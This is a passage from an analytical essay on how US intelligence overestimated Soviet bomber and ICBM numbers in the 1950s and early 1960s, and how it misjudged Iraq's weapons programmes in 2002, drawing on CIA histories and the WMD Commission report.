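The Soviets built all their Bisons at the Fili plant in Moscow. Kaplan describes how Air Force analysts estimated what the plant could produce. They took the size of the buildings from German aerial photographs from the Second World War, and attachés reported any extensions. The analysts then calculated the most efficient use of the floor space. They assumed that the plant worked two shifts and that its output would rise along a "learning curve", a rule American aircraft makers used to predict how fast production speeds up with experience. They also assumed that the Soviets would open a second plant once the first reached its peak.

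None of these assumptions was absurd, but their errors multiply. Four assumptions that each overstate production by 50 percent will together overstate it by a factor of about five. An office can therefore produce a near-worst-case estimate without anyone choosing to.

The problem was harder to notice because analysts also assumed that the Soviets would build the force they seemed to need. American studies had suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to attack all their likely targets. The factory calculation gave roughly the same number, which seemed to confirm it. Yet a rival may not want what analysts think it wants, or may decide that it costs too much. The 1956 estimate acknowledged that it relied partly on judgments about what Soviet leaders would think they needed. It also warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead, which they did.

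The best evidence against the forecast came from the bombers' tail numbers. The CIA had no authority to analyse Soviet forces, but it was allowed to study the Soviet economy, and an economist named Edward Proctor used that permission to obtain the data on aircraft production. His staff already knew how to read Soviet factory markings. In the attachés' photographs they found Bisons with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings gave the dates of manufacture, which showed that about as much time had passed between the aircraft ending in 22 and 24 as between those ending in 24 and 31. The plant had therefore probably not had time to build aircraft ending in 25 to 29. Proctor's staff concluded that the Soviets were making Bisons in batches of five, rather than the batches of ten that the Air Force had assumed.

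The Air Force replied that the sample of tail numbers was too small, and that batches of five did not fit the plant's floor space, the air show or Soviet intentions. The sample may well have been small, but it was evidence of how many bombers the plant had made. The floor space showed only how many it could make, and the Air Force was assuming the Soviet intentions.

By 1958 the agencies had cut their forecasts of Soviet bombers to nearly the right number. Garthoff credits the CIA's analysis of the factories and photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. Kaplan says the argument was deadlocked until October 1957, when the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The agencies could then lower the bomber forecast without giving up their view of Soviet aims, by supposing that the Soviets had decided to build missiles instead. Both accounts may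 be right, since the analysis gave the agencies a reason to change the forecast and Sputnik let them do it without much embarrassment.

### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

In August 1957 the Soviets truthfully announced that they had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Americans called the missile the SS-6, and the Soviets used essentially the same rocket to launch Sputnik.

That December the agencies wrote in a special estimate that the Soviet missile programme might already be on a "crash" basis. In a paper in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz, one of the agency's specialists on the Soviet Union, calls this the greatest overestimate of the period. The agencies thought the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961. Politicians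 and journalists compared the forecasts for Soviet missiles with the American plans and called the difference the missile gap.

Kaplan says that the Air Force had essentially crossed out "bombers", written "ICBMs", and kept the number 500. This is a little unfair, since the missile was real and the agencies were watching its tests. But they had no evidence that the Soviets were producing it in quantity. The number of American targets had not changed, so an estimate of how many weapons the Soviets needed would be much the same for missiles as for bombers.

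By 1958 the Air Force was also estimating the floor space of missile factories from U-2 photographs. As they had with the bombers, its analysts assumed that the factories would use the space efficiently, that production would follow a learning curve and that more plants would be added later.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by announcing on 5 February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written inside the CIA by Parkinson and Potter, reports that a CIA paper of that June accepted the claim as fact. In August 1960 US intelligence agencies still judged that series production had probably begun in early 1959, although they had no direct evidence of the rate of production. The date matches Khrushchev's speech, though the agencies may have had other reasons for choosing it. The US Army's intelligence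 chief objected that nothing suggested the Soviets had made more missiles than they needed for testing.

### The estimate of February 1960

The central document of the missile gap is *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (NIE 11-8-59), which the United States Intelligence Board, a committee of the intelligence agencies' chiefs, approved on 9 February 1960. In it, the agencies forecast for the first time how many launchers would be ready to fire, because missiles in storage were not a threat. Parkinson and Potter compare these forecasts, and the higher ones in the Air Force's dissent, with the numbers that analysts established later in the 1960s.

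| Date | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers | Agencies' overestimate | Air Force overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 | 9 times | 9 times |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 35 to 50 times | 46 times |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | 7 to 9 times | 10 times |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | 4 to 5 times | 7 times |

The agencies' forecasts were too high by the largest ratio for mid-1961, only 16 months ahead, because the Soviets had hardly begun building launchers. The overestimate grew from at least 136 launchers for mid-1961 to at least 259 for mid-1963. The agencies were right that the Soviets would eventually build a large force, but the Soviets did not reach even the lowest forecast for mid-1961 until more than two years after that date.

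The Air Force's dissent was about later years and did not cause the error for 1961. Its figure of 185 for that year lies inside the agencies' range, and every member of the board thought more than 200 launchers unlikely by then. The disagreement came from different views of what the Soviets wanted. Most of the board thought they wanted enough missiles to deter an American attack, or to strike first if they thought one was coming. The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, thought they wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building until they had it.

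The board had considered a worse case, in which the Soviets would have 400 to 500 launchers in mid-1961. Its analysts calculated that this many could severely damage the air bases of the Strategic Air Command, which operated the American nuclear bombers. The Soviets could reach that number only with a crash programme, and the board saw no sign of one, so it settled on a lower range. According to Parkinson and Potter, the bottom of that range corresponded to the output of one missile factory and the top to that of two.

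The estimate of February 1960 was only partly a case of worst-case estimating. The board offered its figures as the most likely ones, and the failure came at least as much from honest uncertainty as from assuming the worst. The highest figure for mid-1961 was less than one and a half times the lowest, although nobody had found an operational launch site outside the Soviet test range. If the estimate had reflected this ignorance, its lowest figure would have been close to zero.

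### The pace of the tests

American radar and listening stations could follow Soviet missile tests well. Sherman Kent wrote in a February 1961 note that the agencies had probably detected virtually all the successful ICBM and space launches, but he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". The tests were the best clue to the speed of the programme because they were the only part the Americans could observe almost completely.

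The Soviets were testing missiles slowly. By the summer of 1958 they had fired about a dozen medium- and intermediate-range missiles but only six ICBMs, and none of the latter for some time. In November the CIA's outside advisers, the Hyland panel, counted 10 tests and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. When the panel met again in late August 1959, the Soviets had carried out only 15 more.

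A country in a hurry to deploy a new missile would presumably test it more often than that. The panel, which included people who ran American missile programmes, concluded that the Soviet pace was "deliberate", and the agencies stopped writing about a crash programme. But the panel still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. The slow tests had moved the estimated date by about two years but barely changed the estimated number. Everyone still assumed the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 widely once they had finished testing it.

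The Soviets had decided, probably in 1958, to deploy only a handful of SS-6 missiles. The SS-6 weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed enormous ground facilities, and used very cold liquid fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. It was excellent for launching satellites but awkward as a weapon, so the Soviets chose to wait for a smaller missile. Continued tests of the SS-6 misled the agencies because they looked like preparations for deploying it. The Hyland panel had asked in 1959 whether some of the supposed missile tests were really work on space rockets, but it still expected the Soviets to deploy the SS-6.

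Garthoff says Air Force analysts took the pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958 and 1959 to mean that the missile had no faults left and that the Soviets were already deploying it, while the CIA, Army and Navy thought the Soviets had run into problems. In 1961 the Air Force cited continued firing of the same missile as a reason to believe that the Soviets had deployed it. Because the Air Force treated both a pause in testing and continued testing as signs of deployment, it could not use the tests to judge whether the missile had been deployed.

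### Looking for the launch sites

In February 1960 Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, reported that nobody had identified any Soviet ICBM launch sites apart from the test range. The agencies could explain this because the U-2 had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union. Inlow and Proctor also asked American contractors what deploying missiles involved, and worked out that a force of 500 would require up to half a million construction workers and a great many factories. They could find no trace of work on that scale, which was harder to explain.

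The Air Force had its own list of suspected launch sites, which it had not shared with the specialists from the other agencies. Earl McFarland, the Air Force colonel who chaired the agencies' missile committee, had to make a formal request to his own service to get it. By April a working group had examined about 95 places. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and called four possible and twelve undetermined. It judged the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

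An analyst from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, sat on the group that continued this work. He recalls in NSA's *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that the group met almost daily and reviewed about six places a day. He believes the agencies could have told John Kennedy around his inauguration in January 1961 that there was no missile gap. He may remember the agencies as more certain than they were, because in June 1961 they still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers.

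The dispute was about how much a failed search should count. Stoertz writes that the estimators decided they could not assume that no missiles were deployed just because they lacked firm evidence of deployment. This was reasonable while the Americans had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, but every suspected site they ruled out should have lowered the estimate a little. In August 1960 the Army's intelligence chief made this argument in a footnote to *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, that year's main estimate of Soviet missiles. He wrote that much of the direct evidence consisted of negative indications, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

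### What each service had to gain

By August 1960 the agencies could no longer agree on a single range of estimates. They described three possible Soviet programmes, and each agency chose the one it found most convincing.

| Agency | Launchers expected by mid-1963 |
|---|---|
| Air Force | 700 |
| State Department and Joint Staff | Between 400 and 700 |
| Director of Central Intelligence | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 200 |
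| Actual number | 91 |

The services' estimates matched their interests. The Air Force operated the American bombers and most of the long-range missiles, so high estimates of Soviet forces strengthened its claim on the defense budget, for which the Army and Navy also competed. In February 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviets to have 200 heavy bombers by mid-1963, while the Army expected 75. Bird and Bird conclude that the worst exaggerations came from the service that stood to benefit most from them.

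Contractors had interests too. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force colonel, told Senator Stuart Symington that the Soviets were testing far more ICBMs than the CIA was reporting. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile. Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who hoped to run for president, took him to see Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. Lanphier told Dulles that his staff were misleading him.

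But the agencies' interests explain which estimates were higher better than they explain how high the estimates were. The State Department had no missiles to buy, yet its analysts' estimates were close to the Air Force's. The Army and Navy had reason to play down the threat, but their forecast for mid-1963 was still more than double the actual number. In February 1960 they had expected the Soviets to have about 140 launchers in mid-1961, when there were four. Even without the Air Force, the agencies would have overestimated the Soviet force many times over. It is also hard to tell from the figures alone whether the Air Force's analysts bent their judgment to suit someone's preferences, which is called politicization, or sincerely believed what suited their service.

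### The Senate hearing and the election

On 29 January 1960 Dulles appeared before a joint hearing of two Senate committees. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired it, asked why the government had changed its "yardstick" for measuring the threat. A year earlier the Secretary of Defense, Neil McElroy, had said that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. His successor, Thomas Gates, had just told Congress that there was no missile gap. Gates explained that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do.

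This change was a step away from worst-case estimating. A forecast of the most a rival could build is nearly always higher than a forecast of what it will probably build, and only the second is an estimate of what will happen. Senators suspected that the government had changed the method to get a more comfortable answer. Dulles denied that the lower figures came only from the new method and said that his analysts had better evidence. He said the Soviets had "a few, say ten" operational missiles.

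Dulles left angry and ordered a much larger effort on Soviet missiles. The CIA set up a task force of about 30 analysts under Proctor. Before that, no more than 10 to 12 analysts in its intelligence directorate had worked full-time on ICBM deployment. After six months Proctor reported that his task force had made no breakthrough and could not yet expect one.

In a footnote to the June 1961 estimate, Roger Hilsman, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, suggested a better way to handle the dispute. He wanted the agencies to report both the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had. Parkinson and Potter see this as rejecting the approach Dulles had defended. But reporting both figures would have given planners a worst case without letting anyone mistake it for the estimate, which neither figure did alone.

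Kennedy made the missile gap a major issue in the 1960 presidential election and blamed President Dwight Eisenhower's administration for it. The NSA analyst defends Kennedy, arguing that he was repeating what the agencies believed at the time. This is fair about the Soviet figures, since the forecast of 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961 was largely unchanged on election day. But the agencies had never compared Soviet missiles with American ones, and the Army and Navy had dissented from the higher figures. Stoertz concludes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it.

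### U-2 flights, Corona and Penkovsky

The U-2 took detailed photographs of a few places. In August 1957 it found the test range at Tyuratam, and its pictures later helped to correct the bomber estimates. But it made only 24 flights over the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower stopped them for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because the Soviets protested. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot one down. Its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was on his way to photograph suspected missile sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. Parkinson and Potter believe that his pictures would have revealed launchers for a new missile and cast doubt on the belief that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 widely.

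Corona, the first American spy satellite, replaced the U-2 over the Soviet Union that August. Its first successful mission produced more usable photographs of the country than all the U-2 flights together. They were much less sharp, but analysts now needed coverage more than detail. One good photograph can prove that a country has a launch site, but to show that it has very few, analysts need photographs of most of the places where sites could be.

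Meanwhile the agencies learned that the Soviets were developing other missiles. In October 1960 a new ICBM exploded at Tyuratam and killed many people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces, who Moscow said had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of flights to the range and then three months without tests, and gradually worked out what had happened. Tests in early 1961 confirmed that the Soviets had a new missile. This gave the agencies their first reason to think that the Soviets might not want many SS-6s.

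In a report of May 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for the Americans and British, called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a tremendous ICBM force that hardly existed, but warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. When Inlow read the report, he recognised that the earlier evidence for production and deployment "really hadn't been much". The agencies did not rely on Penkovsky alone, and their June estimate was still far too high.

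Satellite photographs taken that summer settled the matter. By September analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. They had ruled out many suspected sites and positively identified three launch complexes, all still under construction. On 21 September the agencies issued *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), known as NIE 11-8/1-61, which put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers.

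The forecast for mid-1963 in this paper shows how much the method had improved. The analysts now began with what they had seen of Soviet construction rather than what the Soviets might need. They had seen that a complex held about eight launchers and took around two years to build. For the high figure of 121, they started with 25 launchers already in service and assumed that eight complexes were under construction and that the Soviets would begin four more by the end of the year. For the low figure of 74, they started with 10 launchers and assumed six complexes under construction and two more to come. They rounded the range to 75 to 125, and the Soviets had 91.

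The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and 250 in mid-1963. The mid-1961 figure was less than half its June estimate but still more than ten times too high. The Air Force argued partly that the Soviets' "current aggressive foreign policy" indicated a substantial ICBM force. Khrushchev's behaviour was poor evidence of this, since a leader with few missiles may bluster to hide the shortage.

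### Were the estimators reasonable?

The estimators have a good defence. Kent wrote in 1961 that the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that they would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the ICBM was "the single unanswerable threat" to American security and military planners needed figures. In 1958 and 1959 the CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles. Stoertz says the agencies shared their evidence, though the Air Force's list of sites was at least one exception.

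The estimators' main assumption, that the Soviets would deploy their new missile, was also sensible. The missile was powerful and reliable, and the Soviets had fallen behind in bombers and had already built shorter-range missiles successfully. Most governments in that position would have deployed it. The estimators did not know that the Soviet leaders had decided to wait, and they could not have learned this directly from the tests or the photographs. When better evidence arrived in 1961, most of the agencies changed their minds within months.

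This defence supports the assumption better than it supports the figures built on it. An analyst in 1960 could reasonably have believed that the Soviets would probably deploy the SS-6 in large numbers, while allowing some chance that they would not. The slow tests and the missing construction workers were both evidence that they would not, and the Army's analysts had said that such negative evidence deserved more weight. The agencies also kept a number close to 500 for two different weapons and through several changes of evidence, which suggests that they paid too little attention to what they could observe.

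American intelligence analysts also underestimated some Soviet weapons. From 1954 to early 1957 they expected the Soviets to level off at about 700 medium-range jet bombers, but by 1960 the Soviets had more than twice as many. In February 1960 they expected 250 launchers for missiles that could reach Europe and Asia but not the United States, and the Soviets eventually built 709. Even in the September 1961 estimate, which was accurate about ICBMs, they forecast only 350 to 450 of these launchers.

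Always assuming the worst would have inflated these figures too. Garthoff blames mirror-imaging. American analysts considered Europe and Asia peripheral and assumed that Soviet planners did too, although American bombers and missiles were stationed close to the Soviet border. Worst-case estimating may still have played a part, since analysts who fear mainly for their own country have less reason to exaggerate weapons that cannot reach it.

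## Treating missing evidence as proof of concealment: Iraq's weapons, 1991 to 2003

In 1960 American analysts gave too little weight to their failure to find Soviet missile sites. In 2002 their successors went further and took a lack of conclusive evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding banned weapons well. United Nations inspectors had found no such evidence since 1996.

Hiding what exists is called denial, and showing what does not exist is called deception. Denial makes secret programmes hard to judge. Suppose inspectors from country A visit a factory in country B and find only fertiliser. B may make only fertiliser there, or it may have moved its chemical weapons out the night before. Finding no weapons is still evidence that B has none, because B might have failed to move them in time. But if A's analysts are certain that B always moves its weapons in time, they will learn nothing from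 this visit or any other.

### The programme that analysts missed before 1991

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated weapons programme. After a coalition led by the United States defeated Iraq early the next year, it became clear that Iraq had been working on several ways of enriching uranium at once and was much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected.

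This account comes from *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005). President George W. Bush appointed the commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, to explain why the intelligence agencies had been wrong about Iraq's WMD.

Iraq gave the analysts more reasons for suspicion after the war. It hid equipment and documents from inspectors, and in 1991 it admitted to enriching uranium only when the inspectors confronted it with evidence. After Hussein Kamil, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of his weapons programmes, defected in August 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made about 30,000 litres of biological agents before the war, compared with an American estimate of up to 1,000.

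The agencies had twice underestimated Iraq after failing to see what it was doing, so they could reasonably conclude that failing to detect a programme was weaker evidence of its absence than they had thought. By 2002 many analysts were treating such failures as no evidence at all. But inspectors had worked inside Iraq from 1991 to 1998 with far more access than the agencies had in 1990, and a large programme would have been harder to hide from them.

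For most of the 1990s the estimates were fairly cautious. In 1997 the agencies' nuclear committee thought that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but said it could not tell whether that period had begun. Analysts of the Soviet bomb also had a usable estimate of how long the work would take, but no firm starting date. In December 2000, two years after the inspectors left, the agencies still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme. During 2002 analysts began to worry about another surprise like the one in 1991.

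### The estimate of October 2002

The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate was much more definite. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country and questioned its officials and scientists.

| Subject | Judgment in October 2002 | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade (moderate confidence) | No attempt to rebuild after 1991 |
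| Biological | Iraq had weapons, and most of its programme was larger and more advanced than before 1991 (high confidence) | Iraq apparently destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992; no mobile factories |
| Chemical | Iraq had resumed production and probably had 100 to 500 tons of agents (high confidence that it had some) | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991; no credible sign of production since |
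| Drones | Probably intended to deliver biological agents | Intended for reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Missiles | Two types exceeded the UN range limit, and Iraq kept up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles | The two types did exceed the limit; no Scuds after 1991 |

The commissioners told Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of these judgments. They also found that each of the three main judgments, on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, relied heavily on a single kind of evidence.

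### The aluminium tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a very fast rotor. In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes of a high-strength aluminium alloy, and they later obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way to Iraq. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuge rotors, but Iraq said they were for 81-millimetre artillery rockets.

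The Department of Energy, which employs the US government's main nuclear experts, disagreed with the CIA. Its analysts thought the tubes were too narrow, and their walls too thick, for a good centrifuge. Its Oak Ridge laboratory found that the tubes could enrich uranium, but poorly. A centrifuge that Iraq had built with German help before 1991 could do four to five times as much enrichment work as one made from these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000, and the department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run that many. Such a large order is easier to explain if the tubes were for rockets, because an army uses rockets up.

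The tubes also had the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department had circulated these details in August 2001. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, said the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the Iraqi rocket's dimensions. The CIA's analysts took the centre's opinion as support for their own.

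In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, which could have helped check whether the tubes were for centrifuges. The agency refused because it had already judged that they were.

The estimate described the price Iraq had paid, up to $17.50 a tube, as high and cited it as a sign that the purchase was important. When asked, an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a tube without the unusually precise finish that Iraq wanted.

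That precision was the best argument for centrifuges, since ordinary rockets did not seem to need it. The Energy Department replied that inexperienced engineers often demand too much precision when they copy a design. The Iraq Survey Group later heard that Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications because their rockets were inaccurate, and partly because they feared their chief. But it also found Iraq was accepting rougher, locally made tubes just before the war, so the precision remains slightly odd. An analyst could reasonably have been suspicious of the tubes in 2001, but by October 2002 the case for rockets was much stronger.

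The agencies all agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and the CIA stressed this agreement to policymakers. A better question was how likely Iraq would be to buy such tubes if it had no nuclear programme. It was very likely, because Iraq was already making rockets from identical tubes. The Army's analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as "a poorly disguised cover story", which meant that almost nothing Iraq said about the tubes could have counted in its favour.

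The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It based this judgment on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of its nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and reports that it was seeking uranium from Niger. *Case Study* calls this position flawed because the other evidence was so thin. The Niger reports were based on forgeries, one of which described a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday.

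Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the estimate's conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. The other agencies' agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because the department with the most nuclear expertise accepted the conclusion but had rejected the main reason for it.

### The source called Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum abroad, told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. That service would not let the Americans question him, but it passed on what he said to the Defense HUMINT Service, the branch of the Pentagon's intelligence agency that handled human sources. The Defense HUMINT Service distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Largely because of these reports, US intelligence agencies went from judging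 that Iraq could have biological weapons to judging that it had them.

Nobody had properly checked who he was. Defense HUMINT saw itself as only a conduit and thought analysts should decide whether to believe him. The analysts found his story technically plausible and consistent with what they knew, but a well-informed liar could have told such a story too. According to *Case Study*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had already called the failure to vet him a "serious lapse" in its July 2004 report, and used the same words for the Army centre's work on the tubes.

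There were many warnings about Curveball. In May 2000 an American official who met him briefly noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the foreign service handling him had said he spoke none. In April 2002 a second foreign service was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but said that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. That autumn, a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the service handling him. By the division chief's account, the representative said that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up, and that the service would deny this if anyone asked.

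In December 2002 CIA officers argued about Curveball at a heated meeting. An officer from the division that dealt with the foreign intelligence service said the agency should not rely on him. An analyst of biological weapons replied that his reports were detailed, accurate and supported by another source. The officer objected that the supporting information showed only that Curveball had been to certain places, and that he could have learned some of the rest from published material. The analyst's view prevailed. The doubts did not reach Secretary of State Colin Powell before he used Curveball's claims at the United Nations in February 2003, and senior officials later gave conflicting accounts of how much they had heard about them.

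Curveball had described mobile factories driving in and out of a particular site, but images from 2001 showed a wall across their route. Analysts discounted this evidence, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool American satellites. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. By then investigators had learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the project began. He had also been out of Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have been present at an accident that killed 12 workers.

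The October estimate cited multiple sources for the mobile factories. Three other people had mentioned them, but in only one report each. American officials had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002, but Defense HUMINT never withdrew his report, so analysts used it again in the estimate. Another of the three took back his story in 2003.

In *Collection and Analysis on Iraq*, four former intelligence officers who reviewed the failure for the CIA describe a similar problem in other reporting on the country (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005). They found that American clandestine reports too often described the same source in different ways, so analysts thought several people had confirmed a claim that only one had made.

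### The tanker trucks

Analysts relied mainly on photographs of trucks when they judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. In spring 2002 they saw a distinctive type of tanker, the Samarra truck, at ammunition depots and other suspect sites. Iraq had regularly used such trucks when it moved chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the 1991 war.

The analysts inferred that the trucks were moving chemical weapons. The shipments were so numerous that Iraq seemed to have issued the weapons to its forces already. To do that, they thought, it must have restarted production within the past year. The estimate therefore stated that Iraq had added much of its stockpile that year.

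The assessment depended on what the trucks were doing. *Case Study* points out that tankers can also carry water or stand by in case of fire, both useful at an ammunition depot. After the war, analysts at the satellite imagery agency re-examined one of the most suspicious sites, the Al Musayyib barracks, with the help of its former commanders. They concluded that the activity had been ordinary maintenance and supply.

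Even the increase in shipments may not have been real. The United States more than doubled its photography of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, with a big expansion in March 2002, the month analysts began to see more trucks. If a truck visits a depot every day, a satellite that photographs the depot once a month will record 12 visits a year, and one that photographs it weekly will record 52. Al Musayyib had not been a regular target before March 2002, so analysts had no normal level of traffic for comparison. Many of them did not know how much the photography had increased.

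The estimators also had some reports from human sources, but considered none of them highly reliable. One defector claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognised that this was absurd but still believed his report that Iraq had learned to stabilise the nerve agent VX. Another source said that a castor-oil factory could help to make sarin, a different nerve agent. Castor beans can be used to make the poison ricin but not sarin, and the analysts resolved the discrepancy by assuming that the factory could make both. It can be reasonable to correct the mistakes of a source who is not a chemist, but the analysts' corrections favoured what they already believed.

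### How uncertain judgments became premises

The WMD Commission calls it "layering" when analysts build one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty of the first. The argument from the trucks is a clear case. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that there was an 80 per cent chance that the trucks were moving chemical weapons. If they were, there was an 80 per cent chance that Iraq had issued the weapons to its forces, and if it had, an 80 per cent chance that it had resumed production. The chance that all three are true is only about 51 per cent, but an analyst who treats each judgment as settled before making the next will still feel 80 per cent sure. Iraq might have resumed production even if the trucks were carrying water, but the photographs would then be no evidence of it.

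The figure for the stockpile grew in a similar way. In 1999 the agencies estimated that Iraq had between 10 and 100 tons of chemical agents. They based this on gaps in Iraq's accounts of what it had made and destroyed, which could mean hidden weapons or merely bad records. In 2002 the estimators raised the range to 100 to 500 tons, taking the new minimum from the top of the 1999 range, although they admitted that they had "little specific information" on the stockpile.

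Judgments about one kind of weapon also supported judgments about another. A senior analyst of chemical weapons recalled that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then Curveball reported that Iraq was secretly making biological weapons. The analysts reasoned that it was probably making chemical ones too, and became more confident that it had a chemical programme. A policymaker who read that Iraq had both would naturally have thought each judgment made the other more credible, when Curveball's lies had raised confidence in both.

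The president's daily briefings included a stream of short articles on Iraq's weapons, and several articles from the same source could seem to confirm one another. Kerr and colleagues found that analysts added more qualifications to their papers as direct evidence ran out, but that nobody took this as a reason to question the basic assumptions. Heavily qualified judgments came to be accepted as facts. In the 2002 estimate, the agencies twice stated that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme before admitting, on page 13, that they knew even less about it than they had before the 1991 war.

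### A reasonable suspicion

The commissioners thought the analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq. Saddam had used chemical weapons, lied about his programmes and obstructed the inspectors until they could no longer work. *Case Study* calls the belief that Iraq still had some chemical weapons capability "in many ways, the only sensible conclusion". The commissioners faulted the agencies for letting a reasonable hypothesis become a presumption and for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had.

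The analysts' earlier papers support this distinction. In the late 1990s the agencies wrote that Iraq could resume production quickly, but that they had no confirmation that it had done so. If they had written this again in October 2002, they would still have been too suspicious, but readers would have known that they were relying on Iraq's past. As with the Soviet bomb, their estimates became more definite and less accurate. Some analysts said that they leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face these weapons. They did not explain this in the estimate, so readers could not allow for it.

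### Why Saddam Hussein behaved as if he had weapons

According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam did not prove that he had no weapons because he was trying to satisfy two audiences. He needed the United Nations to lift the economic sanctions that were ruining Iraq, which it would do only if he disarmed. But he also feared Iran, against which he had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and he did not want it to know that he had none left.

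He had the remaining weapons destroyed in 1991, when inspections proved much more thorough than he had expected. Iraq had not declared these weapons and kept no adequate record of destroying them, so it could not account for them later. Analysts took the gaps as evidence of a hidden stockpile. After Kamil's defection, Iraq released documents to show cooperation, but they mostly confirmed that it had been lying before. Iraqi officials went on obstructing the inspectors even when they had nothing incriminating to hide, because a successful inspection would have revealed how weak Iraq was.

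The agencies had most of what they needed to think of this explanation. In a 1993 paper they called the sanctions Saddam's "Achilles' heel". They could easily have asked whether he might give up his weapons to escape the sanctions, but in the same paper they listed as an assumption that he would not fully comply with the United Nations. In 12 years they produced no paper examining whether he had destroyed his weapons. The senior intelligence officer for the region said the idea would have been very hard to publish even as an exercise in arguing the other side.

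Mirror-imaging does not explain this mistake well, because other Arab governments and many foreign intelligence services also made it, and Saddam's own generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. Perhaps six or seven senior officials had known of his decision to halt the programmes. *Case Study* concedes that analysts who considered the possibility would probably still have rejected it. But they might have examined Curveball and the tubes more closely. They would also have had to admit that Saddam's obstruction was poor evidence, since they could expect it whether or not he had weapons to hide.

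### A belief that no search can correct

The likelihood ratio makes this last point exact. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, an analyst multiplies its odds by this ratio. If Saddam was equally likely to obstruct inspectors whether or not he had weapons, the ratio is 1, and his obstruction should not change anyone's mind. If he was twice as likely to obstruct them when he had weapons, the ratio is 2, and the odds that he had them double.

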